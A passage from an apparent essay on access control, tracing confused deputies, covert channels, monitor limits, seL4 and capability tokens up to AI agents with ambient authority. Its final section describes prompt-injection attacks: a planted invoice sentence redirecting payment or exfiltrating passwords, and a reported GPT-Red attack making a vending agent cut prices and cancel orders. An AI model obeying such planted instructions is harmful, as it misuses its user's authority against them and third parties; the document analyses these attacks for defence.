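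Their more surprising result is about confused deputies. They needed an exact definition first, and believed that theirs was the first. Write $E[c](r)$ for the final contents of location $r$ when an attacker's code $c$ runs as part of a larger program $E$. Write $c(r)$ for the final contents when the attacker's code runs alone, with only the attacker's authority. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every $c$ that lets it finish and every location $r$ that the attacker cares about,

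$$\big(\forall c' :\; E[c'](r) = E[c](r)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\exists c'' :\; c''(r) = E[c](r)\big)$$

where $c'$ ranges over code that also lets the program finish. In words, either the attacker's choice of code makes no difference to what ends up in $r$, or the attacker could have put the same thing there without help. Hardy's compiler fails both tests. The customer controls what goes into BILL by choosing which program to compile, and he can't write to BILL himself.

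Here is the compiler attack as a small program:

```
# attacker's code
output := write_capability(BILL)

# compiler's code, with full authority
contents_of(output) := compile(source)
```

Rajani and colleagues call this *explicit designation*, because the attacker supplies the reference to the resource under attack. The access-control rules let the program run and the bills are lost, but the capability rules stop it at the attacker's line because his code is not allowed to hold a capability for BILL.

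The next program has no such line:

```
# attacker's code
note := 42

# deputy's code, with full authority
BILL := note
```

The attacker writes only to `note`, which he is allowed to do. The deputy already has a capability for BILL and copies the attacker's number into it. This is *implicit designation*. The capability rules find nothing wrong, because every piece of code holds only the capabilities it should, yet the attacker has chosen what goes into the billing file. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection through a web server that is trusted to write to a database. The attacker doesn't even need to supply the number:

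```
# attacker's code
flag := true

# deputy's code, with full authority
if flag then BILL := 41 else BILL := 42
```

The theft from Harlow's customer is closer to these last two programs than to Hardy's story. The customer at Tymshare named a file he had no right to use, whereas the attacker in the invoice example names his own bank account, where he has every right to receive money. He lacks authority over the owner's money, but the assistant has it. Requiring a capability for every account named would not stop him, because he could supply a genuine one for his own.

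Capabilities do prevent every confused-deputy attack under two restrictions, both of which concern the locations that the attacker wants to change but can't write to himself. Privileged code may not contain a capability for any of these locations, and no such capability may be stored in memory when the program starts. With both restrictions in place, the deputy never gets a capability for anything worth attacking, but the compiler also can't write its own billing records. Rajani and colleagues say that such restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

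The one exemption is for code that a programmer marks as *endorsed*, which declares that it is meant to act on someone else's input. The compiler needs this if it charges by the size of the customer's program, since the customer then legitimately influences his bill. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that run through endorsed code.

Rajani and colleagues then tried tracking *provenance*, a record of which sources a value came from. The system keeps the access-control rules and labels each value with the lowest-ranked principal whose data went into it. If two principals can't be ranked against each other, the label is one that ranks below both. Before code writes a value to a location, the system compares the value's label with the location's owner. In the program that copies `note` into BILL, the 42 carries the attacker's label, so the system blocks the write.

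This simpler tracking misses the program with the `if` statement. Both 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's own code, so neither has the attacker's label. To catch the attack, the system must also record that which line ran depended on the attacker's `flag`, and apply the attacker's label to every write until the `if` statement ends. Rajani and colleagues proved that, without the two restrictions, this full tracking prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language except those involving endorsed code.

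It also blocks programs that do no harm:

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Simple provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the file to write to | attack succeeds | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Attacker supplies the value to write | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| Attacker supplies the condition of an `if` | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | blocked |
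| No attacker; code copies a lower-ranked principal's data upwards | runs | runs | blocked | blocked |

The harmless program in the last row illustrates a serious problem with paying invoices. Both account numbers came from the same email, so both get the lowest label, and full provenance tracking would block the payment to Harlow as well as the one to the attacker. The assistant's developer could endorse the payment code so that Harlow gets its 480 euros, but the theorem would then no longer rule out a payment to the account ending in 9082.

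## 1973 to 2009: what a monitor can enforce and what it takes to verify one

Rules such as full provenance tracking tend to block harmless actions as well as attacks because a monitor observes only one run of a program. Whether a secret leaked, or whether an attacker influenced a result, depends on what the program would have done with different inputs. Even when a monitor can enforce a policy, someone has to show that the monitor works. This was first done for a complete general-purpose kernel in 2009, as far as that kernel's builders knew.

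### Leaks that no access check covers

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on private data. Even if the access checks work perfectly and the service can read only what the customer gives it, it may still produce wrong answers or pass the data to its owner. The customer has any wrong answers as evidence, but will generally see no sign of a leak. Preventing such leaks is the *confinement problem*.

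The service could leak the data by writing it to a file in the service owner's directory or sending the owner a message, and access checks can prevent both. But the owner also has to receive a copy of the bill, and the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to between a few bits and tens of bits.

Lampson credited his subtlest examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Suppose the service may read three files that its owner can write to, called `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`. By opening a file, the service causes the owner's attempt to open it to fail, so an open file can stand for 1 and a closed one for 0. The service sends one bit like this:

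1. The service opens `data` to send a 1, or leaves it closed to send a 0. It then opens `sendclock` to show that the bit is ready.
2. The owner's program finds `sendclock` open, tests `data`, and opens `receiveclock` to show that it has the bit.
3. The service finds `receiveclock` open and closes `sendclock`.
4. The owner's program finds `sendclock` closed and closes `receiveclock`, and the service can send the next bit.

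A reference monitor would approve every step, because both programs have permission to open these files. The service can also send information without using files. If it alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, another program can detect the change in the machine's speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code can make it reliable as long as the service has some effect on the speed.

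Lampson used *covert channel* for paths like the last one, which nobody intended for passing information at all, and classed the file trick as misuse of storage. Later writers used the term more broadly. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* includes storage. Its classic case is a program that fills a system-wide table so that a program with lower clearance can test whether the table is full. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs won't necessarily remove it. An agent's monitor can also create a covert channel if somebody can observe which calls it refuses.

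Lampson's simplest remedy was to bar the confined program from calling any other program. This is impractical because even asking the operating system to open a file counts as a call. His alternative was to let the customer determine everything the service puts into the bill and the covert channels. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, as a company does when it sends a purchase order, and the service could refuse the job. The operating system would make the service's effect on the machine match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

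All of this requires a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. By 1980 the US Department of Defense had settled for limiting the rate of leaks. Stephen Walker of the department wrote in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* that a security kernel could completely eliminate unauthorised direct access, but that some indirect channels would always remain, since somebody can send a signal by switching the machine off. One user had decided to tolerate leaks at about the speed of a teletype but not at the speed of a line printer. That may be sensible for a large database, but it is less so for a password, which is short enough to leak through a slow channel.

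### Schneider's theorem

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out a limit on what monitors can enforce. It considered all mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would violate the policy, including reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls. Because these mechanisms don't analyse the program's code, they can't predict its later steps or work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

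An *execution* $\sigma$ is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Let $\Psi$ be the set of all conceivable executions, $\Psi^-$ the set of finite ones, and $\Pi$ the set that a particular program can produce. A security policy $P$ accepts or rejects the whole set $\Pi$. A monitor can enforce $P$ only if some test $\hat P$ on single executions meets three conditions.

The policy must judge each execution separately:

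$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat P(\sigma)$$

An execution that has violated the policy must stay in violation whatever happens next. Here $\tau\sigma$ means $\tau$ followed by $\sigma$:

$$\forall \tau \in \Psi^-:\ \neg \hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \big(\forall \sigma \in \Psi:\ \neg \hat P(\tau\sigma)\big)$$

The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending.

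Finally, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, where $\sigma[..i]$ means the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$:

$$\forall \sigma \in \Psi:\ \neg \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \big(\exists i:\ \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i])\big)$$

Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Access control is one, since the bad thing is a forbidden operation. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, but he didn't claim that they can enforce all of them. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

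"Harlow eventually gets its money" is not a safety property, because an execution that hasn't yet paid Harlow might still do so later. Schneider gave a similar example about a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make him deliver it. For the business owner, a halting monitor can at most prevent wrong payments.

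Schneider described enforceable policies with *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states and moves between them as the program takes steps. If there is no arrow for the program's next step, the monitor halts the program. This one, adapted from Schneider's example, forbids sending anything after reading a secret file:

```
 start
   |
   v             read secret file
 [ no secret read ] ------------> [ secret read ]
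   |          ^                     |         ^
   +----------+                     +---------+
  any other step                any step except send
```

The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a secret file. But "send" must cover every way of sending, and Schneider warned that some might be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A designer could easily miss Lampson's file trick, for example.

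### Why information flow is different

The automaton is a crude way to keep a secret, since it also blocks a harmless message such as "finished". One might hope for a monitor that blocks only messages that reveal the secret. Consider two programs that each read a secret bit and then send one digit:

| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | sends 1 | sends 1 |
| Program B | sends 0 | sends 1 |

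Program A reveals nothing because it always sends 1, while program B sends the secret itself. When the secret is 1, the two programs take the same steps, so a monitor observing that run can't distinguish them. Detecting the leak requires comparing that run with a run of the same program in which the secret is 0. An information-flow policy therefore fails Schneider's first condition.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as "no send after reading a secret file". Schneider pointed out that the strictest policy forbids every execution, so a designer who tightens the rules has to consider how much useful work they block.

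Rajani and colleagues also define a confused-deputy attack by comparing executions, because their definition depends on whether the result would differ if the attacker had written different code. A monitor that catches every such attack will therefore block some harmless programs. Better engineering can reduce the number of harmless programs blocked, but not to zero.

### Monitors that edit

Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. They called these *edit automata*.

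Suppose the owner requires a log entry after every payment. A payment with no log entry yet violates the policy, but the violation disappears when the entry arrives, so this isn't a safety property. A halting monitor would have to stop the program at the payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment back while the program continues as if it had gone through. The monitor releases both actions when the program writes the log entry, and it never releases the payment if the program doesn't write one.

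Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any *renewal property*, provided that the policy permits doing nothing and a computer can decide whether a finite execution is valid. With $A^\omega$ for the set of infinite executions, a renewal property satisfies

$$\forall \sigma \in A^\omega:\ \hat P(\sigma) \iff \{\tau \mid \tau \text{ is a finite prefix of } \sigma \text{ and } \hat P(\tau)\} \text{ is infinite}$$

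A policy is a renewal property if an infinite execution is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any policy made up of complete transactions, such as a payment followed by its log entry. The policy "every program that opens a resource eventually closes it" is not a renewal property if there are several resources, because a program could eventually close each one and still always have at least one open.

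The method works only if the monitor can pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues gave email as a case where it can't. If a program needs the reply to an email before it can continue, the monitor has to send the email, and can't take it back if the program misuses the reply. A payment raises the same difficulty when the assistant needs a confirmation from the bank. Edit automata don't help with information flow, because they too observe only one execution at a time.

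### Kernels after Anderson's report

While theorists worked on these limits, engineers were trying to build the kernel that Anderson's panel had proposed. Work began in 1973 at MITRE, a research organisation that worked with the Air Force, and in 1974 at UCLA. MIT, Honeywell and MITRE spent 1974 to 1976 designing a kernel for Multics. By the late 1970s the Defense Department was paying for KSOS, a Unix-compatible system, and for a secured version of IBM's VM/370.

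Walker explained how a small kernel could support existing Unix programs. A separate layer above the kernel, the *emulator*, translated Unix requests into kernel operations. The kernel's size depended partly on the hardware. On the PDP-11, devices had direct access to memory, so the software that controlled them had to be trusted too.

The Guard, a planned use of KSOS, connected a secret database to a less secret one. Staff or software removed the secret material from each reply, and the kernel then showed the reply to a security officer, who decided whether to release it. The kernel could ensure that no reply bypassed the officer, but a person judged whether the reply gave anything away.

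Proving these kernels correct was much harder than designing them. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that the UCLA team completed 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years. The simplifications that made verification feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower. The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), a capability-based design from the research institute SRI, never had substantial proofs about its code.

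In 1985 the Defense Department issued criteria for evaluating secure systems, known as the Orange Book. The higher classes incorporated Anderson's three requirements and also required developers to look for covert channels and estimate how fast each could leak information. The top class, A1, required a formal specification of the design and a proof that it followed the security policy, but only an informal demonstration that the code matched the specification. This was realistic in 1985, but it left the step from specification to program, where Walker had placed one of the two highest risks, without a formal proof.

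### Checking the checks in Linux

In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) judged that certification had generally failed to make widely used operating systems more secure. They took on the more modest task of looking for missing checks in Linux.

The Linux Security Modules project had inserted *hooks* throughout the kernel, each of which calls a security module just before a sensitive operation to decide whether to allow it. The developers could have checked every request in one place, at the boundary where programs make requests of the kernel, but a program might then swap one file for another after the check and before the kernel used it. In general, a checker outside the system it guards can check different arguments from those the system finally uses. Hooks inside the kernel avoid this problem,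 but it is much harder to know that they cover every sensitive operation, because any kernel function may touch sensitive data.

Edwards and colleagues modified a compiler to make the kernel log its sensitive operations and the checks that preceded them. They assumed most hooks were in the right place and searched for exceptions. For example, if a system call checked an operation on one path through the code but not on another, something was probably wrong. They found three misplaced hooks in the file system, which have since been fixed. This method can only find errors in code that runs during the tests.

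The same three researchers then examined the source code without running it. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) labelled each sensitive object "unchecked" where a function first obtained it. Passing a hook changed the label to "checked", and functions that operated on the object required the "checked" label. If a path between functions reached the operation without passing a hook, the CQUAL tool reported an error, as a compiler does when a program uses text in place of a number. The researchers found several potential vulnerabilities and showed that an attacker could exploit one of them. Later kernels included the fix.

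Zhang and colleagues distinguished complete mediation, which requires some check before each sensitive operation, from *complete authorization*, which requires the right checks. A monitor that checks the amount of every payment but never the payee provides complete mediation, yet it would let the assistant pay a thief.

Neither study established that Linux checked every access. The source-code analysis left out global variables, which held less than 2% of the sensitive objects, and assumed that kernel code reached sensitive data only through a known list of data types. Still, the skilled kernel programmers who placed these hooks by hand missed some cases, which is a good reason not to rely on inspection alone.

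### The seL4 proof

In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, met its specification. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means it leaves most of an operating system's work, including nearly all control of devices, to ordinary programs.

Klein and colleagues gave most of the figures below. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gave the number of verified lines and estimated that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and documentation.

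| | |
|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code |
| Code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines of C |
| Size of the proof | 200,000 lines |
| Work on the kernel itself | about 2.2 person-years |
| Work on the proof | about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 |

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an *abstract specification* of what each operation does, a more detailed specification of how it does it, and the C code. The team generated the detailed specification from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. When the kernel chooses which program to run next, for example, the abstract specification allows any program that is ready. The detailed one requires a search in order of priority, and the C code carries out that search with linked lists.

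The team proved that each description *refines* the one above it by defining a relation between the states of the two levels and showing that every step at the lower level matches a step allowed at the higher level, leaving the two states related again. The C code therefore never does anything that the abstract specification forbids. Most of the labour went into more than 150 *invariants*, facts that must hold before and after every operation. One example is that a reference to an object always points to an object of the right type.

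The theorem covers every program that might run on the kernel, including malicious ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no program can subvert it with a buffer overflow or malformed arguments. Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a second version had found 16 defects in it. The team found another 144 during verification, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one place the code tested for the wrong value when checking whether a device had sent a signal.

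Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, cache management and hardware were correct, and they did not verify the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They acknowledged that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answered that the specification is a third of the length of the code and much easier to reason about. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what users want.

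A proof also adds work to later changes. seL4 controls access with capabilities. After the first stage of the proof, the team added a capability that a program can use only once, to reply to a message. This changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions about how the kernel creates and deletes capabilities. Verifying the kernel again took about one person-year.

In seL4, a program can send a message to another program or use a block of memory only if it holds a capability for doing so. The kernel records which capabilities derive from which others, so that it can find and cancel every capability for a block before reusing it. By 2009 the team had also proved security results about a high-level model of this access-control system, but had not yet connected them to the proof about the code.

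If the owner's assistant ran on seL4, the kernel could confine it to the capabilities somebody had given it. To pay invoices, the assistant would need a capability to communicate with the payment program. The kernel would then deliver the request to pay the account ending in 9082, as its specification requires.

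## 1999 to 2024: capabilities as signed tokens

seL4 and the capability systems before it prevent forgery by keeping capabilities in protected memory, but that protection ends at the edge of the machine. The business owner's bank runs on other computers, and whatever her assistant's software sends arrives as a string of bits that anybody could have typed. To cross a network, a capability has to become a *capability token*, a piece of data that a service checks before it acts. Cryptography replaces the protected memory: the issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature over the token's contents, and nobody without a suitable key can produce a signature that matches.

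### Certificates that grant permissions

An ordinary digital certificate links a name to a *public key*, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the matching *private key*. In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) argued that this was the wrong link for access control. An SPKI certificate links a permission directly to a key, because a name rarely helps a service determine whether someone may do what they ask. Lampson, who described the access matrix in 1971, was a co-author.

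Each certificate yields five items: the issuer's key $I$, the recipient's key $S$, a yes-or-no flag $D$ for whether the recipient may delegate, the permission $A$ and the validity dates $V$. A service combines two certificates like this:

$$\langle I_1,S_1,D_1,A_1,V_1\rangle + \langle I_2,S_2,D_2,A_2,V_2\rangle \;\rightarrow\; \langle I_1,S_2,D_2,\,A_1\cap A_2,\,V_1\cap V_2\rangle$$

The step is valid only if the first recipient issued the second certificate ($S_1 = I_2$) and had permission to delegate. Suppose the bank certifies the owner's key for all payments from her account, and she certifies her assistant's key for payments of up to 480 euros to Harlow. The intersection of the two permissions is the smaller one, the assistant's. The owner can't grant access to her neighbour's account, because the bank never gave her that access.

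The working group argued about the delegation flag. Some members thought forbidding delegation was pointless, since a holder can lend out the private key or run a service that signs requests for other people. The group kept the flag because it assumed people value their keys too much to lend them. The objection is still sound and applies to every design in this section.

Certificates like these never became common on the web. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues blamed slow cryptography, the systems needed to revoke certificates, and long-lived public keys that let services track people (*Macaroons*, 2014). Websites instead used *bearer tokens*, secret strings that work for whoever presents them, such as the browser cookie that keeps someone logged in.

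### The macaroon chain

Birgisson and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed the *macaroon*, a bearer token whose holder can narrow its permissions without asking anyone. They called the conditions in it *caveats*. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string. Only someone with the key can compute the string, and nobody can work out the key from the string.

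The bank starts with a root key $K$, which it keeps secret, and a public identifier that lets it find $K$ again. The first signature is HMAC of the identifier under $K$. The identifier and that signature make up the owner's token, which allows any payment from her account. Her software then adds three caveats, using each signature as the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "id-7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = ...4417")
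s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 480 EUR")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 31 October 2026")
```

The token that she gives the assistant's software contains the identifier, the three caveats and `s3`. It doesn't contain `K`, `s0`, `s1` or `s2`.

To pay Harlow, the software sends the bank an account number, an amount and this token. The bank then does the following:

1. It uses the identifier to look up `K`.
2. It recomputes `s0`, `s1`, `s2` and `s3` from the text in the token.
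3. It compares its own `s3` with the one it received.
4. It checks every caveat against the request and the clock, and pays only if all of them hold.

Suppose a thief copies the token and changes the payee to the account ending in 9082. The bank computes a different `s1`, so its `s2` and `s3` differ too, and the comparison fails. The thief would need `s0` to repair the chain and `s2` to delete the expiry date. He can add a caveat, because he has `s3` to use as the next key, but this doesn't help him. If he adds "payee = ...9082", the payee has to be both accounts at once, so the thief can't use the token to pay anybody.

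This restrains only people who receive the narrowed token. The owner's software still has `s0` and can make a token for any payee. If the assistant's software held the broad token and let the model write the caveats after reading Harlow's email, the chain would protect the caveat "payee = ...9082" just as well.

The three caveats also don't limit the assistant to one payment. Each caveat tests only a single request, so the assistant could pay Harlow 480 euros every minute until the end of October. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep a record between requests. For example, a caveat could include a payment number that the bank marks as used after the first payment.

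A macaroon permits whatever its caveats don't rule out, which fits poorly with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that offers only reading and later adds a delete operation. Old macaroons with no caveat about operations would then allow deletion, unless the service refused it for old tokens or had put a version number in them. Caveats themselves fail safely, because the service refuses a request if it can't confirm that a caveat is true.

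Macaroons' main advantage over certificates was speed. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while making an RSA signature took 458 and generating a new pair of RSA keys took 54,000. In a trial photo-sharing website on a local network, checking a macaroon with four caveats added an average of 470 microseconds to a request. Macaroons are therefore fast enough for a service to issue a fresh token for every access, with a lifetime of a few seconds.

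### Conditions that somebody else checks

The bank can check an amount or a date itself, but it doesn't know which account is Harlow's. A *third-party caveat* makes the token useless without evidence from another service.

Suppose the owner's accountants keep a list of suppliers' accounts they have confirmed by telephone. Her software leaves out the payee and adds a caveat for the accountants' service to satisfy. Let $s$ be the macaroon's signature at that point.

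1. The owner's software picks a random key $r$.
2. It encrypts $r$ together with the words "supplier = Harlow Printing" so that only the accountants' service can read them. The result is $c$.
3. It encrypts $r$ again, this time under $s$, which gives $v$. The bank will be able to read $v$ because it can recompute $s$.
4. It adds $c$ and $v$ to the token. The new signature is $\mathrm{HMAC}(s, v \,\|\, c)$, where $\|$ means joining the two together.
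5. The assistant's software sends $c$ to the accountants' service, which decrypts it, looks up Harlow and returns a second macaroon, called a *discharge*. The discharge begins with the signature $\mathrm{HMAC}(r, c)$ and has two caveats of its own, "payee = ...4417" and an expiry one minute away.
6. The assistant's software sends both macaroons to the bank. The bank decrypts $v$ to get $r$, uses $r$ to check the discharge, and then checks the caveats in both.

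The payee now comes from the accountants' records, which the planted sentence can't change, and the bank would refuse a payment to the account ending in 9082. The bank doesn't need an arrangement with the accountants. This still depends on somebody having telephoned Harlow, and the first invoice from a new supplier would have to wait until somebody telephoned that supplier too.

Before sending the discharge, the assistant's software ties it to the main macaroon, for example by hashing the two signatures together. Otherwise a fraudulent website that received the pair by mistake might use the discharge to satisfy the same caveat in a token of its own.

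Third-party caveats also help with revocation. The owner can require a fresh discharge every minute from a service she controls, and end the assistant's access by telling that service to stop issuing them. This has much the same effect as a forwarder in an object-capability system. Without such a caveat, the bank can either delete the root key, which cancels every token derived from it, or wait for the token to expire.

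### Public keys and a logic language

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can also make one. If the bank's payments, statements and cards run as separate services, they must either share the key or send every token to one central checker. If they share the key, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can issue tokens for all of them.

Birgisson and colleagues sketched a public-key version that avoids this, but thought it might require too much computation because every step needs a new key pair. Newer signature schemes generate keys far faster than RSA. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) presented a public-key token format in which a service can check tokens without being able to issue them.

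A Biscuit is a list of *blocks*. The issuer writes the first block, which grants rights, and holders can add blocks that restrict those rights. According to the Biscuit documentation, each signature covers the content of a block and the public key for the next one. The bank signs the first block with its root private key and includes a new private key in the token for signing the next block. The owner's software signs her block with that key, deletes the key, and adds a new one for the next holder. Removing the owner's block would require the deleted key. A holder can also *seal* a token so that nobody can add to it.

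The other change is in how people write conditions. Clever Cloud complained that a macaroon's caveat is basically an array of bytes, so every service has to design its own way to encode and test one. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language made of facts and rules. The invoice token would look like this:

```
First block, signed by the bank:
  right("owner-account", "pay");

Second block, added by the owner's software:
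  check if payee("...4417");
  check if amount($a), $a <= 480;
  check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-31T00:00:00Z;
```

The bank supplies facts about the request, such as `payee("...9082")` and `amount(480)`, and every check must succeed. Even then, the bank refuses the request unless one of its own rules allows it.

A thief might add a third block with the false fact `payee("...4417")` and then ask to pay the account ending in 9082. Under the Biscuit specification, a check in the second block by default uses only facts from the first block, its own block and the bank, so it ignores the false one. For the same reason, a later block can't grant new rights. Each block also has an identifier, which the bank can add to a revocation list to reject that token and every token derived from it.

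Neither macaroons nor Biscuit is as well established as the tokens most web services use. Madden (2024) gave the lack of a standard as a reason to avoid macaroons, in slides on how to use them. Biscuit has a written specification, and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a June 2025 release.

### OAuth tokens and theft

The token the owner's bank issued for her assistant was probably an access token under OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012 for giving one application access to an account at another. The bank's authorization server issues such a token after the owner approves a list of *scopes*, which are short strings such as `payments` whose coverage the bank defines. A bank could define one scope per supplier, but a scope usually covers a whole kind of action.

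The scopes are fixed once the server has issued the token. The assistant's software can ask the server for a narrower token when it renews access, but can't narrow the one it has. Birgisson and colleagues compared macaroons with OAuth for an online editor that needs one photo for a few seconds. They could derive a macaroon for that photo in about 5 milliseconds. Following OAuth strictly would require a new token and a series of redirects for every photo. They wrote that in practice the editor might get read access to all the user's photos for an hour or more. They were promoting their own design, but the owner's payment token has the same fault.

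RFC 9396, an extension from 2023, lets an application request something much more specific, such as one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. The owner would then have to approve that payment on the bank's website and notice the four digits herself.

Most OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. In April 2022, GitHub reported that an attacker had used stolen OAuth tokens, issued to the developer services Heroku and Travis CI, to download data from dozens of organisations without needing their passwords.

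*Sender-constrained* tokens make a copied token useless on its own. DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession" and standardised in 2023 as RFC 9449, works like this:

1. The assistant's software generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token.
3. For every request, the software signs a short statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
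4. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

A thief who finds the token in a log file can't sign the statement without the assistant's private key, but a thief who controls the assistant's software can use that key. The signed statement also leaves out the body of the request, which is where a payment's account number normally goes.

DPoP therefore does not stop the Harlow invoice attack, in which the attacker never steals the token. The assistant's own software makes the request, signs it with the right key and sends it to the right address.

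*Token exchange*, standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets one program pass access to another. Suppose the assistant's software wants a separate invoice-checking program to read the owner's bank statements. The software sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a new one, perhaps with fewer scopes or for one particular service. The new token can record that the checking program is acting for the owner, and who acted before it. Unlike a macaroon's holder, the software has to contact the server each time, and the server's policy decides what it gets. The server can therefore refuse a transfer and keep a record of it, whereas someone can narrow a macaroon and email it to a stranger without the bank knowing until the stranger uses it.

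| Design | Who can narrow it? | Does it name the resource? | How does someone revoke it? | What can a thief do with a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPKI certificate | A holder with permission to delegate | Yes, if the issuer writes it in | Expiry, revocation list or online check | Nothing without the private key |
| Macaroon | Any holder | Yes, if the issuer or a caveat does | Delete the root key, withhold a discharge or let it expire | Anything the caveats allow |
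| Biscuit | Any holder, unless sealed | Yes, if a block does | List a block's identifier or let it expire | Anything the checks allow |
| OAuth bearer token | Only the server, by issuing another | Usually only a kind of access | Cancel it at the server or let it expire | Everything in its scopes |
| OAuth token with DPoP | Only the server, by issuing another | Usually only a kind of access | Cancel it at the server or let it expire | Nothing without the private key |
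| Token from an exchange | The server, when a holder asks | Often the service, rarely the item | Cancel it at the server or let it expire | Whatever the new token covers, unless it also needs a key |

Developers can combine macaroons with OAuth and with proof of possession. Madden showed that macaroons can work as OAuth tokens, with scope and expiry as caveats, and Birgisson and colleagues described a caveat that requires the holder to prove possession of a private key.

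### What remains of an object capability

A signed token can't be forged as long as the cryptography holds and the issuer keeps its key secret. Macaroons and Biscuits also retain attenuation, which lets a holder narrow a token's authority. Narrowing a macaroon takes only one more HMAC and doesn't require keeping a forwarding object running.

Confinement is harder to enforce with signed tokens, because a token is text and can be sent over any channel that carries text, not only through an existing capability. If an agent's software shows the model its token, a planted instruction may get the model to reveal the token to an outsider.

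Birgisson and colleagues argued that caveats help macaroons avoid this problem, because a token tied to one computer or one logged-in user is useless elsewhere. They declined to call macaroons capabilities because holding one is necessary but not sufficient for access. Their argument holds for someone who copies a token, but not for a legitimate holder who makes requests for other people.

Tokens also tend to lose the property that Miller and colleagues called no designation without authority. They can keep it, as in Birgisson and colleagues' proposal to put a macaroon inside a web link to a private photo, so that the link identifies the photo and carries the right to see it. In most requests, however, the software sends the token and the name of the resource separately, as in the keys model. The software behind the owner's assistant has only one token for her bank and attaches it to every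 payment, so it has ambient authority over her account, and changing the token's format would not alter that.

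## 2022 to 2025: agents that run with all of their user's authority

When developers first connected language models to tools, they usually chose the quickest design, in which one program ran the whole loop. That program stored the user's credentials, which stayed valid long after any single task had ended, and on every turn it offered the model every tool the user might want. The business owner's assistant works this way. It can make payments while searching her mail, and its bank token remains valid after it has paid Harlow.

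Giving an agent all of its user's authority saves everyone from working out in advance what a task requires. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an imagined assistant called Marvin, whose user asks it to read the latest email from Julia and add her action items to his to-do list. This task requires Marvin only to read one message and write to one list. But if Marvin can also delete mail, because its user may want that some other day, it might follow instructions in a stranger's email to delete everything.

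### A deputy that can change its goal

An agent set up this way has ambient authority, because its software attaches the user's token to any call the model writes. If a sentence planted by an attacker prompts the call, the agent becomes a confused deputy.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used the agent's authority to cancel an order that a customer would have had no right to cancel.

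The comparison with Hardy's compiler is imperfect because an attacker can give a model a new goal, while the compiler misused a file name but only ever compiled. The sentence in Harlow's email could be an instruction to search the owner's mailbox for passwords and send them to the attacker in the reference field of a one-cent payment. The model can work out that sequence of calls from the tool descriptions, even though none of the assistant's developers planned it.

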